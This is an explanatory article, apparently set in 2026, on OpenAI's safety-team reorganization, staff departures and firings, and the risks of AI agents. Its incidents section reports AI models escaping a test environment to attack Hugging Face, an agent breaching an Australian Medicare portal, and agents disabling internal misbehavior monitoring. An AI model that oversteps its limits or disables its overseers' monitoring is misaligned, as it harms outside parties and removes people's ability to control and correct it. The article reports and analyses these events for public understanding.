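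The departures came at a bad time. According to Axios's summary of an August Wired report, the teams overseeing alignment for OpenAI's most powerful models were in the middle of a "messy reorganization" while the company was dealing with models that had escaped their test environments and hacked other companies' systems. Even if new managers learn the job quickly, they have less experience of how earlier problems arose and which fixes failed.

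The Financial Times found that staff were also tired of being reorganized. OpenAI had spent the spring cutting projects in the name of focus, but CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, a summary on an Israeli business news site, quotes one source describing "a bubbling sense of anxiety that they're not focused enough on the ball".

### Did OpenAI disband its preparedness team?

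In mid-August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this. Its spokesperson said the team still had leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement (AI that helps to build better AI), all reporting to Jain. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), which the site corrected after hearing from the company, adds that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team.

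The two accounts differ less than their headlines suggest. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) notes that the Financial Times had also described specialists taking responsibility for separate subjects, and that OpenAI doesn't dispute this. Nobody appears to have lost a job. The accounts differ on whether the specialists still form a team when leading them is no one's sole job.

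That could matter for risks that involve more than one subject. A model skilled at hacking, for instance, might break into a laboratory's files and find dangerous biological information. Someone in charge of preparedness alone would have good reason to look for such combinations. Jain can look for them too, but she also has to run the rest of Safety Systems.

Dividing the work may also have advantages. TNW notes that people can file warnings with a central risk team and then forget them, while specialists closer to the engineers may get problems fixed sooner. But the article is probably wrong that these decisions now belong to "the teams shipping the product". Its update quotes OpenAI as saying that the specialists report to the head of safety, who is outside Brockman's product organization.

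Scandinaro, who had come from Anthropic in February, stayed at OpenAI and moved to work on self-improving AI. His new job is narrower than his old one but arguably at least as hard.

Brockman publicly defended the restructuring. He did not run the safety teams but reportedly oversaw security, which may be why he was the one to comment. According to CTech, he said that better technology needed "more robust" safeguards and that the change would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development".

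Engadget and TNW both report that OpenAI described the restructuring as "streamlining" before its IPO, and they mention the campaign against "side quests" as background. Both credit Altman with that phrase, but it was Simo's. Neither article shows that OpenAI treated preparedness as a side quest, which would mean the policy that ended Sora also hurt its safety teams.

OpenAI's safety process slowed the company down that August. According to TNW, OpenAI held back its next model early in the month after finding that the model's hacking abilities had reached what the company called a critical threshold. In a podcast interview with Sources, *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s next model and the AI backlash*, Altman said that "getting AI safety right is more important than any company's momentum" and discussed slowing parts of OpenAI's research and delaying a major training run because of the Hugging Face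 attack.

OpenAI's decision to hold back a model in early August is evidence against the view that it had stopped caring about safety, since delays set back a company that is trying to catch a rival. But OpenAI announced its next major model, Astra, on 3 September. If that was the model it held back, the delay lasted only about a month.

### Why do agents raise the stakes?

A chatbot's mistakes usually do damage only if a person acts on them. If a bookkeeper asks a chatbot how to remove duplicate customer records from a database, it may suggest a method that would also delete records that aren't duplicates, but she has a chance to notice before she follows the advice. An agent with access to the database can delete those records itself and then email the shortened list to the sales department.

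The agent also runs database commands with her permissions, so ordinary security measures that keep strangers out won't stop it. Because it carries out many steps in a row, an early mistake can affect every later step, and she might not look at the result until the agent has finished.

Approval requests and sandboxes reduce these risks, but they have to work for far more people than before. *Take an invented failure rate of one serious mistake a week for every million users:*

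| Weekly users of agents | Serious mistakes a week |
|---|---|
| 4 million (Codex in May 2026) | 4 |
| 40 million (Codex and Work in October 2026) | 40 |
| 1.2 billion (everyone who used OpenAI's products weekly in September 2026) | 1,200 |

To keep mistakes at four a week, OpenAI would have had to make its agents ten times as reliable between May and October, and 300 times as reliable if every user had one. The true failure rate is unknown and surely varies by task, but these multiples don't depend on it. The need for greater reliability is the reorganization's clearest effect on safety work, because the plan's purpose was to bring agents to all of ChatGPT's users.

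In July, OpenAI released its new agent, ChatGPT Work, to the public in the same week that its head of safety said he was leaving. The agent ran on GPT-5.6, and by Zeff's summary, OpenAI's own assessment had found that this model showed some "concerning forms of misaligned behavior" compared with earlier models.

### The Hugging Face attack and other incidents

On 16 July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers, said it had suffered an unusually automated cyberattack. Five days later OpenAI revealed that its own models were responsible. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) explains that OpenAI had been testing how well the models could exploit vulnerable software, but they got out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face. They were trying to get information they needed for their task, according to the Associated Press story *OpenAI fires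 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026).

The breach was serious, but the immediate harm was limited. Observers told Booth it was the first real case of an AI system acting outside its developers' control, which researchers had long feared. A similar failure in a hospital or power grid could have been much worse.

The attack is limited evidence about ChatGPT Work, because OpenAI had told these models to hack something, and people don't ask for that when they use an agent for office work. But the models also found a way around a barrier to get something they needed. That behavior is relevant to any agent, since office agents meet barriers too, such as folders they aren't allowed to open.

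TNW gives OpenAI some credit, only partly deserved, for disclosing the escape at Black Hat, a security conference, when it could have stayed quiet. OpenAI had already published its account on 21 July, after Hugging Face had made the attack public and reported it to the police without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI did identify itself as the source, and it brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate. METR published a detailed report in late August.

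OpenAI went on to disclose smaller cases in which its agents misbehaved. It had published 19 by 16 October, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In one from June, an agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

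A few days later, OpenAI described two more cases, in which agents had weakened the company's own safety monitoring. Rao (2026), in *OpenAI agents disabled internal misbehavior monitoring system*, took them as a sign that AI can undermine even the safeguards built to control it. According to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI said the agents might only have been too persistent in carrying out routine instructions, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

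These disclosures are hard to compare with others because a company that looks carefully for misbehavior and publishes what it finds will appear worse than one that doesn't look. CTech mentions reports of similar behavior by models from Anthropic and Meta, which didn't go through OpenAI's reorganization, so at least part of the problem comes from the technology.

### The October firings

By 2 October there were reports that OpenAI had fired three researchers after an internal investigation. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026), some material may have gone to an outside safety organization. OpenAI publicly confirmed the firings a week later, after the three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, had published a letter to the company's safety oversight groups.

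OpenAI said it had fired them for a "breach of trust", because they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It added that the decision was "not about safety concerns or speaking out". It didn't say which information was involved or what each of them had done with it.

The researchers accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak wrote that the reason he was given for his dismissal was how he had communicated with METR, the organization OpenAI had brought in, and that "talking to METR" was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to preserve people's ability to monitor advanced AI. The letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Chan reported that all three feared the way OpenAI talked about their dismissal had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety.

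Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work, and a company can enforce the rule for good reasons or because the work has become inconvenient. To judge between the accounts, an outsider would need to know what the three shared, whether their managers had approved it, and how OpenAI treats people in other departments who make similar mistakes. OpenAI has not published any of this.

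Even if OpenAI was right on the facts, the firings could make outside checks less effective. Evaluators such as METR depend on employees to answer their questions. If employees aren't sure which answers could get them fired, the cautious ones will say less. OpenAI could reduce this problem by publishing clear rules about what staff may tell evaluators.

Another safety employee, David Robinson, resigned around the same time. He said he had led the writing of the safety reports that accompanied OpenAI's major launches, and he argued in an essay in The Atlantic that the company's "culture is broken". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) relays TechCrunch's account of the essay, which did not connect his resignation to the firings.

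Robinson mainly objected to "iterative deployment", OpenAI's term for its habit of releasing products, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. He wrote that it "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures were growing as the systems became more capable. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures. His criticism applies to Brockman's plan for agents, but the habit is much older, since OpenAI released ChatGPT that way in 2022.

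### What does Brockman say about alignment?

In the September interview with Thompson, Brockman said he had cared about AI safety since before OpenAI existed and had run a weekly reading group on it at Stripe. He called human judgment, oversight and control "absolutely critical to maintain, and to maintain forever". He argued that people matter because they are human, and not only because they can do tasks.

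He also said that Astra was OpenAI's "most aligned model yet" and that much of its compute had gone into safety and alignment. He didn't give a figure, which would have been useful after the dispute over Superalignment's 20%. "Most aligned yet" also compares Astra only with OpenAI's earlier models, and Astra could behave better than all of them and still cause more harm because it can do more.

For safety, the most revealing part of the interview is Brockman's account of how Astra uses a computer. Older agents could work only with programs that someone had connected to them, which he said kept them out of a great deal of software. Astra can look at a screen and use a mouse and keyboard, so he called it "almost this universal connector". He acknowledged that businesses would need guardrails, oversight and a way to track what agents do, and said OpenAI was working on all three.

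The missing connections to other programs had unintentionally limited the harm an agent could do. For example, an agent couldn't pay the wrong person if it had no way to open the payroll program. Once agents can use any program that a person can, OpenAI and its customers have to set limits deliberately. According to Brockman, agents gained this ability before the controls were finished.

Brockman seems to regard safety and speed as compatible. In his view, more capable models make alignment more important, and OpenAI pays for alignment partly by building and selling capable models. Many of his critics would accept the first point, but they doubt that a person responsible for products, sales and data centers will slow down when safety and speed conflict.

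In November, The Information described Brockman as pushing OpenAI toward cybersecurity and "a Showdown Over AI Safety". Commercial and safety goals can conflict in cybersecurity. A model that finds weaknesses in software is valuable to a company that wants to fix them, but the same ability led OpenAI to hold back a model in August.

### Did the product reorganization cause any of this?

| 2026 | Products | Safety |
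|---|---|---|
| February | OpenAI releases the Codex app | News that OpenAI has disbanded the mission alignment team |
| May | Brockman reorganizes the product teams | No announced change |
| July | OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work; Simo steps down | Safety teams move under Glaese; Heidecke, Achiam and Agarwal leave; OpenAI reveals its models attacked Hugging Face |
| August | Rajic replaces Dresser | OpenAI denies disbanding preparedness; Bakalar leaves; OpenAI slows a model |
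| September | OpenAI announces Astra | Brockman discusses alignment with Thompson |
| October | Codex and Work pass 40 million weekly users | OpenAI confirms three firings and discloses more incidents |

None of the safety changes was part of the reorganization that OpenAI announced in May. The mission alignment team no longer existed by then, and Chen, who didn't report to Brockman, announced the July merger. Neither the merger nor ChatGPT Work can explain most of the 19 incidents that Fortune counted, because those took place in May or June, before both.

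The most likely connection is that both sets of changes had the same cause. Chen said OpenAI had to coordinate its safety work better because it was training and releasing models faster. Competition with Anthropic was at least part of the reason for the faster pace, and a major reason for combining the product teams. In that case, OpenAI would probably have reorganized its safety teams even if Brockman had kept ChatGPT and Codex separate.

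A more direct link is possible, and a few kinds of evidence would support it:

- a memo or a witness showing that Brockman or one of his division heads had asked for the July merger
- a launch that safety staff wanted to delay and product leaders pushed through
- a fall in the safety teams' share of compute or staff after May
- an explanation from Heidecke, or another of the people who left, that blamed the product plans

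The compute figures would be especially helpful. OpenAI could publish them without exposing any employee's private complaints.
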